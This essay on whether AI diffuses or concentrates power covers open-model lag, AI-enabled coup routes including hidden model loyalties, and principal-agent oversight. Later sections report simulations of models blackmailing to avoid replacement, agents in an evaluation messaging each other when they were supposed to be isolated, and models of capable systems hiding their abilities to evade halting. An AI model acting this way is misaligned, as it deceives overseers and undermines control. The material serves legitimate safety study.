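Today's drone fleets still need many people. OCHI's 15,000 drone crews show how many Ukraine's drone war takes. Cincinnati doubled the size of its drone unit and took officers off patrol to fly the aircraft. Police departments are starting to let one operator supervise several drones, which would reduce the number of pilots, but people still have to maintain the aircraft, supply the parts and make arrests. Because a drone cannot handcuff a suspect or guard a prison, control by drone alone would work best for a ruler who only needed to frighten or kill people.

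### Jammers, interceptors and spare parts

An enemy can also fight back, often cheaply. Jamming makes many drones useless by drowning out the radio signals between them and their pilots. Drones can get around this with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind them, or with software that lets them continue without a pilot. The software also removes a person who could have refused to attack, and the military case for using it grows stronger as enemy jammers improve.

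Defenders can shoot drones down with other drones. Ukraine builds thousands of these interceptors, each costing a small fraction of the price of the million-dollar missiles that the United States has used against drones in the Middle East. Suppose an attack drone costs $30,000. A $1 million missile used to stop it costs 33 times as much. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and one in three hits, stopping the drone costs $9,000 on average. By March 2026 Ukraine's army was forming platoons to fly interceptors, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026).

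Money and computing power do not guarantee a large fleet either. The Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of drones between 2023 and 2025, but Steckler and Winter-Levy report that it delivered only hundreds. Ukraine, with far less of both, built a huge drone industry and used 3D printing to reduce its dependence on Chinese parts. A supplier can limit even a fleet with excellent software by withholding motors or batteries. Drones also need charged batteries, and the archive of their footage needs data centres. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia had relied heavily on Western servers, which limited how much drone footage it could save.

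Most of these defences are available to an army but not to a person who lives under a police drone's route. In the United States, it is illegal for her to jam the drone's signal or shoot it down. She can draw her curtains, but only if she knows it is there, and leaked footage from San Francisco's police shows that drones have filmed people for minutes without being noticed.

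## Will the gap close as AI spreads, or give a small group lasting control?

A woman who lives under a police drone's route may be able to run the same AI model as the police, but she still has no drones, archive of footage or data centre. Optimists point out that for many everyday jobs, such as checking a lease or finding a cheaper phone contract, the model gives her most of what she used to lack. Pessimists worry about the computing power, data and weapons she will never have, and about rulers who no longer need other people's help. There is some evidence that AI helps people catch up with experts and companies. The fear of lasting control rests mostly on theory, but open models do little to address it.

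### Expert help for people who could not afford it

Bank customers who complain are writing to people who answer complaints for a living. In *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment*, Shin and Kim (2024) ran AI-detection software on more than 820,000 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The likely use of language models rose sharply soon after ChatGPT came out, and complaints probably written with a model's help were more likely to win relief from the company. Some of this may be because early ChatGPT users were already better at complaining.

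The results for medical advice are less encouraging. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and co-authors gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. The experiment shows that people can have access to a model that can identify a condition and still not find out what it is. The models dated from 2024, though, and newer ones may be better at asking for the details that people leave out.

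At work, AI has often helped beginners most. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, cite several studies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff. They doubt that AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little human input, would narrow the gap between workers in the same way. They also cite a field experiment with small businesses in Kenya, in which an AI adviser made no clear difference on average, but owners who were already doing well gained from it and those who were struggling did worse.

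### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Customers often overpay because comparing prices takes time. If it takes an hour to compare internet providers, and a customer values that hour at $20, her provider can charge up to $20 more than a rival before she would gain by comparing. If an AI agent did the comparison for ten cents, the provider could charge only up to ten cents more.

In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill*, a columnist describes how Meta's agent, Muse, found a cheaper plan from the columnist's own internet provider, then offered to phone the company's retention team and push for a lower bill. This is a single anecdote, and the columnist warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. A provider that expects every customer's agent to haggle could raise its opening price, and anyone without an agent would then pay more than before.

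Agents could also make agreements possible that are too much trouble today. Sharp and colleagues mention this as a way for people to coordinate without a central authority. Suppose a music venue earns an extra $1,200 a year from late concerts, while 200 neighbours each lose sleep they value at $10. If each neighbour paid the venue $7 to close early, it would receive $1,400 and everyone would be better off. But if negotiating would take $20 worth of each neighbour's time, nobody will start. Agents that settled the terms for ten cents each would make the deal worthwhile. Each neighbour would still rather let the other 199 pay, though, and her agent may try to arrange that.

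### How far behind are open models?

The value of wide access depends partly on how far the models that anyone can download lag behind the best ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general ability was eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

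Other measures put open models further behind. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Poor hosting of the open models by outside companies may explain part of that difference. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

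A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Comparisons of released models also leave out any unreleased models that developers are using internally.

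A four-month lag hardly matters to someone checking a lease, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose opponent needs the better model only once.

### The case for giving it to everyone

George Hotz, an engineer known for hacking the iPhone, says superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, frightens him only if one person or a small group has it and he does not. He argues that a farmer rules his chickens because he is more intelligent than they are, and that limits on open models would leave most people in the chickens' position. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*), he said the threat comes from people who use AI to manipulate others. His preferred defence is for each person to have an AI system that works for them. He founded a company, tiny corp, to keep a small number of people from controlling too much computing power.

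Hotz accepts that many of these systems would behave badly, but he expects their aims to conflict, so none could overpower all the rest. This depends on nobody getting too far ahead, and he thinks a new algorithm might give its discoverer a tenfold advantage but not a millionfold one. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, replies that a small lead can multiply. A team with a very capable system could run a thousand copies of it and have them work on making it more efficient.

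Hotz would also support limiting any one organisation to perhaps 20 per cent of the world's computing power, so even he does not rely on open models alone to keep power balanced.

Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that prosperity comes from empowering individuals, that the main purpose of superintelligence is invention, and that safety rests on a "balance of power". He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power could make it safe. In a passage quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he writes that most other laboratories build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so the balance of power would shift if those laboratories led.

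Critics question whether Meta would give people that power. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* argues that "access is not power", since users don't control a personal agent supplied by a huge platform. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that Zuckerberg's essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never the word "advertising", although advertising brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter and pays for its computing power. If advertisers also end up paying for the agent, it may have an incentive to recommend something other than the cheapest internet plan.

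Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* points out that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay suit Meta's business. They include quicker approval of data centres and legal protection for training models on other companies' model outputs. Zuckerberg also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which seems inconsistent with a plan to give superintelligence to everyone. The Platformer article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of Meta.

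Zuckerberg's argument could be right even if it serves his interests. Platformer's more serious objection is that he never explains how a balance of power would handle an irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Competing interests can restrain a company that overcharges, because its customers leave, but they do much less to restrain someone who needs to succeed only once and does not care what happens afterwards.

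### How a small group could take control

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to use such systems in a coup, and that this could happen even in an established democracy.

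*AI-enabled coups* describes one route to a coup, in which AI systems that obey only the leader replace the soldiers and civil servants even dictators now rely on.

A small group could also gain lasting control by hiding a loyalty inside a system that many people trust. A developer, or someone on its staff, could train a model that behaves normally but serves one person when it matters. Distributing more copies of that model would make this worse. If an army, a tax office and a television network all run the same model, one hidden loyalty affects all three. A hidden loyalty in a popular open-weight model would spread the same way. Wider access to AI helps only if the additional models come from developers whose models do not share the flaw.

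In the third route, Davidson and colleagues describe senior figures in a company or government who get exclusive access to superhuman abilities and use them to gain power until they can stage a coup. This requires no replacement of staff and no hidden loyalty. If a company that normally runs ten million copies of a model for its customers set aside 1 per cent for its chief executive, he would have 100,000 copies working around the clock on advice, hacking and planning. Customers might notice only slightly slower service.

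All of this depends on abilities that AI systems may not reach soon, and the argument doesn't measure how likely a coup is. A group with superhuman planners would still need something to carry out the plan, and today's robots and drones depend on many people.

To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. They agree with Hotz that no group should have the best AI to itself. But sharing a system with a parliament, a court and a few rival agencies is very different from letting anyone download it.

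### When does a lead become decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Whether an AI project gets one depends on how quickly its systems improve relative to its lead over rivals.

Suppose the leader is four months ahead, and the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months. The leader's systems can then handle tasks twice as long as anyone else's, which is useful but unlikely to be decisive. Now suppose AI systems take over AI research and the doubling time drops to two weeks. After four months, the leader has gone through more than eight doublings, while a rival still four months behind is only starting the first. The leader's systems can then handle tasks about 400 times as long as the rival's.

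A rival could catch up sooner by stealing the model or copying its methods. The leader's progress could also slow because it lacks chips or because some experiments take months no matter how clever the researcher is. And the ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into military or political power. Still, the example shows why a short lag in 2026 is weak evidence that no one will ever pull far ahead.

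Control could also last longer than in the past, because a dictator's human supporters grow old, quarrel and look for a successor, and AI systems need not. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust the systems they used. Misaligned systems, whose aims differ from their operator's, could then easily take power for themselves.

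### Central control without local knowledge

Hayek expected central planners to fail because much of the knowledge they needed would stay with people on the spot. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local know-how into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting a headquarters process far more of that data.

Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers, who might each run a café. When headquarters coordinates the cafés, a manager's extra effort produces λ times as much. Without headquarters, it produces only a share α of what the two could achieve together with that one café. Headquarters can process information from only *K* of the cafés. If the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, the total gain is higher when they own their cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to learn what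 the neighbourhood wants. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, and if the managers are alike, central ownership is sure to do better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with an α of 0.2, if headquarters can process information from only 20 cafés, coordination has to make a manager's effort about six times as productive before central ownership is sure to win. If headquarters can process information from all 100, an improvement of slightly over 20 per cent is enough.

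The change began long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct its shops when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. This decline fits the model but doesn't prove it, because chains had other advantages over small shops, such as buying in bulk.

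The same reasoning can favour the independent café. If a headquarters' expertise in pricing and ordering also becomes transferable, a café owner could rent it and keep her business. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but think the need for coordination will still favour central control when a business's parts depend heavily on one another. They also expect people to keep an advantage in rare situations, where AI has little data to learn from.

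Larger companies are still a long way from permanent rule by a few people. Five competing chains can each be run from a single office without any of them controlling the country. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that economic power can turn into political power through lobbying and the AI systems that choose and summarise the news. They write that how far this goes depends on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

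### The same model, a thousand times over

*Agentic Inequality* divides unequal access to AI agents into three parts: whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. An open-weight model helps with the first two. But Sharp and colleagues point out that computing power and the skill to use the model become the limits once everyone has it, and that rich organisations have more of both.

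Suppose a tenant and her landlord are in dispute over a deposit, and both use the same open model. She runs one copy and he runs 1,000. Each copy searches the lease, the letters and past cases for an argument that would win. How much his extra copies help depends on how hard the argument is to find:

| Chance that one copy finds it | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
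| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

If a copy costs ten cents to run, the tenant can match almost all of the landlord's advantage in the top row for $10. In the middle row she would have to spend about as much as he does. In the bottom row both will probably fail. This agrees with research that Sharp and colleagues cite, in which adding agents improved results more on harder tasks.

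The table assumes that every copy searches independently. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the gains from adding more can shrink sharply. A landlord with 1,000 identical copies might do little better than a tenant with a few dozen.

The landlord's records are harder for a tenant to match. If he has 5,000 past tenancies on file, he may know that most tenants give up after the first refusal. She could run a million copies of her AI agent on her own lease without finding that out. If he is in dispute with 1,000 tenants at once and runs 1,000 copies, he has one per case, just as each tenant does, but he keeps the results of every case. Tenants could pool their experience through a shared app, although the app's operator would then have a file on all of them. Sharp and colleagues describe how such an advantage can grow, as better data improves a company's agents, which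 attracts more users and brings in more data.

Extra computation stops helping once there is nothing better to find. A patient who has the right diagnosis gains nothing from running another thousand copies of an AI, and neither does a customer who has found the cheapest plan. Extra computation can stay useful for much longer when rivals compete to be first. If two trading firms spot the same underpriced share, the faster one takes the profit, so each has a reason to keep spending on speed until little of the profit is left.

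### Is defence cheaper than attack?

Encryption protects people with little computing power well against those with far more. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so ten extra bits multiply the work by 1,024. A defender can therefore cancel out an attacker's thousandfold advantage in computing power by lengthening her key by ten bits, which takes almost no effort.

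Attackers therefore usually look for mistakes in the software instead. Suppose a program has 50 serious flaws and its maker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The maker's chance of finding all 50 is only about 8 per cent, and an attacker needs only one that the maker missed. But the maker can search before the program goes on sale, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it.

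Defenders benefit from getting access to a powerful model first. In August 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders, and that Anthropic had run a similar programme with its Mythos model. If an equally capable open model follows four months later, defenders have that time to find and fix flaws. This is a reason not to give everyone the newest model at once, but early access for a few also lets the developer choose who gets protection. A small hospital that installs updates once a year could still be exposed.

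Defending against manipulation may also take little effort. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests software that traces where a claim came from and highlights misleading language. An AI agent could check every claim a sales chatbot makes, which few people have time to do. But Forethought also expects unequal access to the best AI and computing power to favour abuse. Such software also protects only people who choose to use it and have good reason to trust it.

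Wide access to AI may be most dangerous in biology. An attacker would need to release a dangerous virus only once, while defenders would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and vaccinate billions of people. An even balance of power between ordinary users' AI agents would not speed up vaccine manufacturing.

### How institutions slow things down

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability turns into power as quickly as either side tends to assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate advances in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of getting organisations to change. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals and courts have other reasons to move slowly, including regulation and the risk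 of lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They would rather strengthen society's defences than limit powerful models to a few holders, which would concentrate power.

The time it takes institutions to adopt AI is a strong reason to doubt that a model could run a country within a week of its release. A would-be dictator who wants to replace his officials with AI first needs the army, the tax office and the banks to hand over their work. That takes years of purchases and testing, during which other people can object.

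But institutions do not slow everybody equally. A cautious hospital may keep an AI adviser from patients for years, while an AI company can use a new model internally the day it is ready. Governments also move faster in wartime, as Ukraine did with its drones. If the organisations that serve ordinary people are the slowest, caution could delay the spread of AI's benefits more than it delays the concentration of power.

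Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI systems beat elite debaters make it harder to assume that human skill sets the limit on persuasion. But they do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because supporting a new policy or giving part of a £1 bonus to charity need not be against anyone's interests.

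### Evidence that would favour each view

Lower prices would not settle the disagreement, because agents could get people a better deal from every shop while a few companies or officials gained control of the computing power the agents run on. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking agent use by income and region, and comparing free agents with paid ones in controlled contests. The table includes their second suggestion, along with some measures of concentrated power.

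| What to measure | Would favour spread | Would favour concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' lag behind the best internal ones | Stays at a few months | Grows, or ability rises so fast that a few months is decisive |
| Deals won by free and paid agents | About the same | Paid agents win by more each year |
| Patients' results when they use AI | Close to what the AI achieves alone | Good only for people who already know a lot |
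| Largest organisation's share of AI computing power | Falls | Rises towards half |
| Suppliers of AI to armies and ministries | Several, with separately trained models | One, or several that resell the same model |
| People needed to carry out a government's orders | Still many, with real power to refuse | Few, with AI doing the rest |

Outsiders can already estimate some of these, such as the lag between released models. The hardest to observe is what a developer does with its own best system before anyone else has it. A company might hold a model back to make it safer or to use it for its own advantage, and the delay would look the same from outside. An independent observer would need to see how much computing power the company uses internally, and for whom, to tell the difference.

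## What if the AI system knows more than its own operator?

A company that keeps its best AI system to itself gains from it only if the system does what the company wants. A grocer's managers may not know that their pricing model charges more after midnight, and the operator of a far more capable system may not understand most of what it does. Economists have long studied a similar problem among employers, shareholders and patients, who also rely on people who know more than they do. Some of the usual remedies work better on software than on people, while others depend on things software lacks. In experiments, weaker judges have sometimes supervised stronger AI systems successfully, but they tend to do worse as the gap in ability grows.

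### Paying for what you can see

LaCroix lists a third difficulty in principal-agent theory, besides hidden information (what the agent is like) and hidden action (what the agent does). Both sides may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court or an outside auditor.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. If the miner works hard, he has a two-thirds chance of a find worth $2,000, and otherwise produces $500. If he slacks, the chance falls to a third. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working harder, so the owner can expect only $1,000 before wages.

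Now suppose the owner pays no fixed wage but offers $100 for a find. Hard work raises the miner's chance of earning it by a third, which is worth about $33 to him on average, so he will work hard if he would accept less than that for the extra effort. The owner can then expect about $1,433 after paying him. She still can't see his effort, but she doesn't need to because the reward gives him a reason to work hard.

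She could also install cameras, or rely on the miner's wish to keep a good name with future employers.

### Which remedies work on software?

An operator can record everything an AI agent writes and every tool it uses, which no employer can do with a person. But someone still has to interpret the recording. If 100 agents each fill a million-token context window, a supervising model with a window of the same size can hold only 1 per cent of their material at once. Rauba and colleagues point out that a person who checks every step may spend longer checking than the task would have taken. The agents' written reasoning may not match the computation that produced their answers, and engineers can read a model's parameters without understanding what they do together.

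Operators can miss a great deal when many agents work at once. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in July. OpenAI reported that on 20 July, a week after an attack on another company had ended, it realised that its agents were probably responsible.

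Incentives also work differently, because the miner's bonus relies on his existing desire for money, whereas a developer uses training to shape what an AI system acts to achieve. LaCroix considers it a key difference that people bring their own aims to a job while an AI system's objectives are programmed. In principle, the developer could therefore remove the conflict instead of paying to overcome it. But nobody can write down everything they want, so training rewards a measurable substitute, and a system can score well without doing what its developer intended.

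Rauba and colleagues doubt that better training rewards will be enough. They cite simulations by Anthropic in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Because the models had no other option, the simulations show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

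It is also unclear what would count as a contract with an AI system. Rauba and colleagues suggest treating the system's public release as the moment of hiring. A system that behaves well in tests only to get released is then a case of hidden information, and one that works against its operator after release is a case of hidden action.

They leave open whether reputation could help. A dishonest miner may struggle to find another job, but an AI agent has no career to protect, and its operator can replace it with a new version every few months. But one copy's behaviour is good evidence about every other copy of the same version, and the developer has a reputation to lose.

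One objection to the comparison is that economic theory assumes agents consistently pursue their own interests, which language models may not do. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption fits these models better than it fits people, because developers train the models to optimise an objective. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained to score well need not pursue a single goal afterwards. But the theory doesn't depend on a scheming agent. LaCroix points out that even an agent with the same aims as its principal can do something she doesn't want because one of them lacks information.

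### A model of people and far more capable AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines what happens when the gap in ability becomes very large. Some people hope that AI systems will always need human help, so both sides will keep benefiting from each other. Mohseni tests this hope with a model in which people and AI systems, each treated as one party, divide a fixed stock of resources. He defines an AI system's goal as whatever it reliably acts to bring about, without making any claim about its inner life.

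If people keep a share *x* of the resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are for people. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI makes resources three times as productive for them, they need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

If the AI side gives people a share *x* of the resources in return for their help, it produces κ(1 − *x*) towards its goal, where κ is its capability. If it keeps everything, it loses their help and produces only θκ, where θ is the fraction of its productivity that remains without them. An AI side that cares nothing for people will therefore share only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ. If it would be half as productive without people, it will give up as much as half of the resources, which is more than the third they need. If it would be 80 per cent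 as productive without them, it will give up at most a fifth, and people end up worse off than before AI.

This condition depends on how much the AI side still needs people, not on capability. Even if it does need them, people may do badly, because the side with the weaker bargaining position can count only on what it would get if talks failed. If a breakdown would leave people with half of what they had before AI, a strong enough opponent can hold them to about that much.

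People also have power if they can harm the AI side when talks fail. Once the AI side no longer needs people and they can't harm it, they stay as well off as before only if it is aligned with them, meaning it gives weight to their payoff. With *s* at 3 and all the bargaining power on the AI side, that weight has to be above 90 per cent when κ is 10 and about 99 per cent when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units in which the two payoffs are measured.

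### When people halt a system

In a two-period version, people can stop the move to a more capable system and keep their present deal, and they do so if they expect the later deal to be worse.

Suppose people now get 60 and the AI side gets 40. An upgrade would create 200 to share, but the upgraded system would be strong enough to leave people only 20, so people halt the upgrade and keep their 60. Both sides would have preferred an upgrade that gave people 80 and the AI side 120, but people have no reason to rely on a promise of that split when the stronger system could break it.

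A moderately aligned system can make this problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, if the AI side gives people no weight, then in 65 per cent of the later situations they halt an upgrade that could have benefited both sides. The figure rises to 86 per cent if the weight is 0.8, because the system gives people a better deal in the first period and they have more to lose. They never halt such an upgrade if the weight is 0.998 or more.

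### When a capable system gains by appearing weak

People also need to know how capable a system is before they can decide whether to halt it. Suppose they halt any system they know to be highly capable, because such systems do more harm than good on average. Continuing to run is worth 10 to a capable system, being halted is worth 0, and hiding its ability subtracts 1. If evaluators detect hiding half the time, hiding is worth 4 on average (half of 10, minus 1), while honesty is worth 0. Every capable system then hides its ability, including the aligned ones. Evaluators who catch a system hiding its ability learn that it is capable, but not that it is misaligned.

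With these numbers, evaluators have to detect more than 90 per cent of hiding to deter a system that cares only about its own goal. Deterring an aligned system takes even better detection, because it also values what people gain from its work. If continuing is worth 100 instead of 10, evaluators have to detect more than 99 per cent of hiding, so a test that deters one generation of systems may not deter the next.

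Better evaluation still helps below that threshold. Suppose one system in ten is highly capable, people lose an average of 20 by running such a system, and ordinary systems are useful enough that people keep running whatever looks weak. If evaluation detects 50 per cent of the capable systems, the undetected ones cause an average loss of 1 per system evaluated. At 80 per cent, the loss falls to 0.4, even though every capable system still tries to hide its capability.

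Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone. If people let capable systems run once they had passed a reliable test of alignment, aligned systems would have less reason to hide their capabilities. But misaligned systems would gain by appearing aligned, so the rule's success would depend on how well the test detected them.

The evaluators may also be AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave a third of their resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and whichever kind keeps more spreads faster. If evaluators catch 80 per cent of the misaligned systems and take half the resources of those they catch, misaligned systems lose 40 per cent on average, which is more than aligned systems give up, so they die out. But if the evaluators come from the same population, each misaligned one among them weakens detection. Once misaligned systems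 make up more than a sixth of the population, their average loss falls below a third and they take over.

### The assumptions behind the model

Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, but the model does not show this. Today's systems depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair machines. If AI keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, this dependence may never end. Mohseni compares the situation to that of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

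The claim that alignment has to be nearly perfect also requires that the AI side's use for extra resources grow without limit compared with people's. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as AI becomes more capable, the required weight levels off. In the calculation above, it would be about 73 per cent if *s* equalled κ. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. The required weight was between 0.9 and 0.9999 in 42 per cent of them when the AI side's value for resources grew with its capability, and in none when it did not. In 37 per cent, people did well without any alignment under either assumption. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

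People might also lose nothing from a breakdown if the AI side could get what it wanted without touching what they have. Mohseni accepts this but points out that the AI side could make them poorer without violence, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Treating people as a single party probably makes halting look easier than it is. A company that stops its own upgrade can't stop a rival's, so it may go ahead even when everyone would be safer if both stopped. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni says, the other party in the model is whoever controls the AI, and alignment means how much those people care about everyone else.

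### How a weaker judge can catch a stronger system's mistakes

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can check that 89 × 97 is correct. A judge may therefore be able to check an answer they could never have produced. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of a set of problems correctly judged 76 to 91 per cent of answers. Part of that difference comes from the easier format, because a model that guesses between "right" and "wrong" will often be correct.

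Some answers are too long to check, but a second AI system can help by pointing to the mistake. Suppose one system adds up a million receipts and another disputes the total. A judge asks the first system for the total of each half of the receipts. If the overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of the half totals is wrong too. The second system says which, and the judge divides that half again. After about 20 rounds only one receipt is left, and the judge can read it.

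This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, which Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, they proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might take an enormous amount of time.

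Real debates may not break down as neatly as a sum, and an argument can be so tangled that even a capable opponent can't show the judge where it goes wrong. The proof also requires a judge who checks the last step correctly. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, though they had no second system to challenge those claims.

### What the debate experiments found

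Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main debate experiment, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In another experiment, participants questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending either statement, and accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

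Debate left people only modestly better than guessing, which would have scored 50 per cent. The two groups' final scores were also only nine points apart, which could be chance with about 100 people in each. Combining several people's judgements worked better. When groups voted after the debate and more confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate before deciding did not measurably improve accuracy.

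AI judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after the debates, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell by six points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When judges had the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer alone. The evidence that debate can make up for a judge's missing information is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can make up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

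Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case with programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging, could solve 62.5 per cent. A critic still raised Flash's judging score by 14 points.

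The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objection without checking it. In one of these pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

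They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first criticism. More rounds may matter when developers use the verdicts to train a model, because the model can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used AI judges to supply the training rewards. When the judge was weakened, an extra turn helped, and the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a standard judge and a shorter debate.

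### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured supervision with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the supervised system's rating at a game is *d* points higher than its supervisor's, the supervisor's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A weaker player wins 24 per cent of the time against an opponent rated 200 Elo points higher, 9 per cent at a gap of 400 and 1 per cent at 800. A lead in general ability does not always produce an equal lead at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games against each other. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised system were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

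| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge would be right half the time just by guessing. Estimated success generally falls further as the gap widens, though in debate it levels off near 50 per cent.

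The estimates allow for supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80 per cent of the time succeed together only 51 per cent of the time. More stages can still help, because the difference in strength between each model and the next is smaller.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, more capable models hid faults successfully more often, mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, their faults were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

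All four games are much simpler than supervising a system in real use, and Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively instead of training them to. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an operator would lose control today. But even if oversight has only a 1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each month, a failure becomes more likely than not after 69 months.

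### What operators can do that employers cannot

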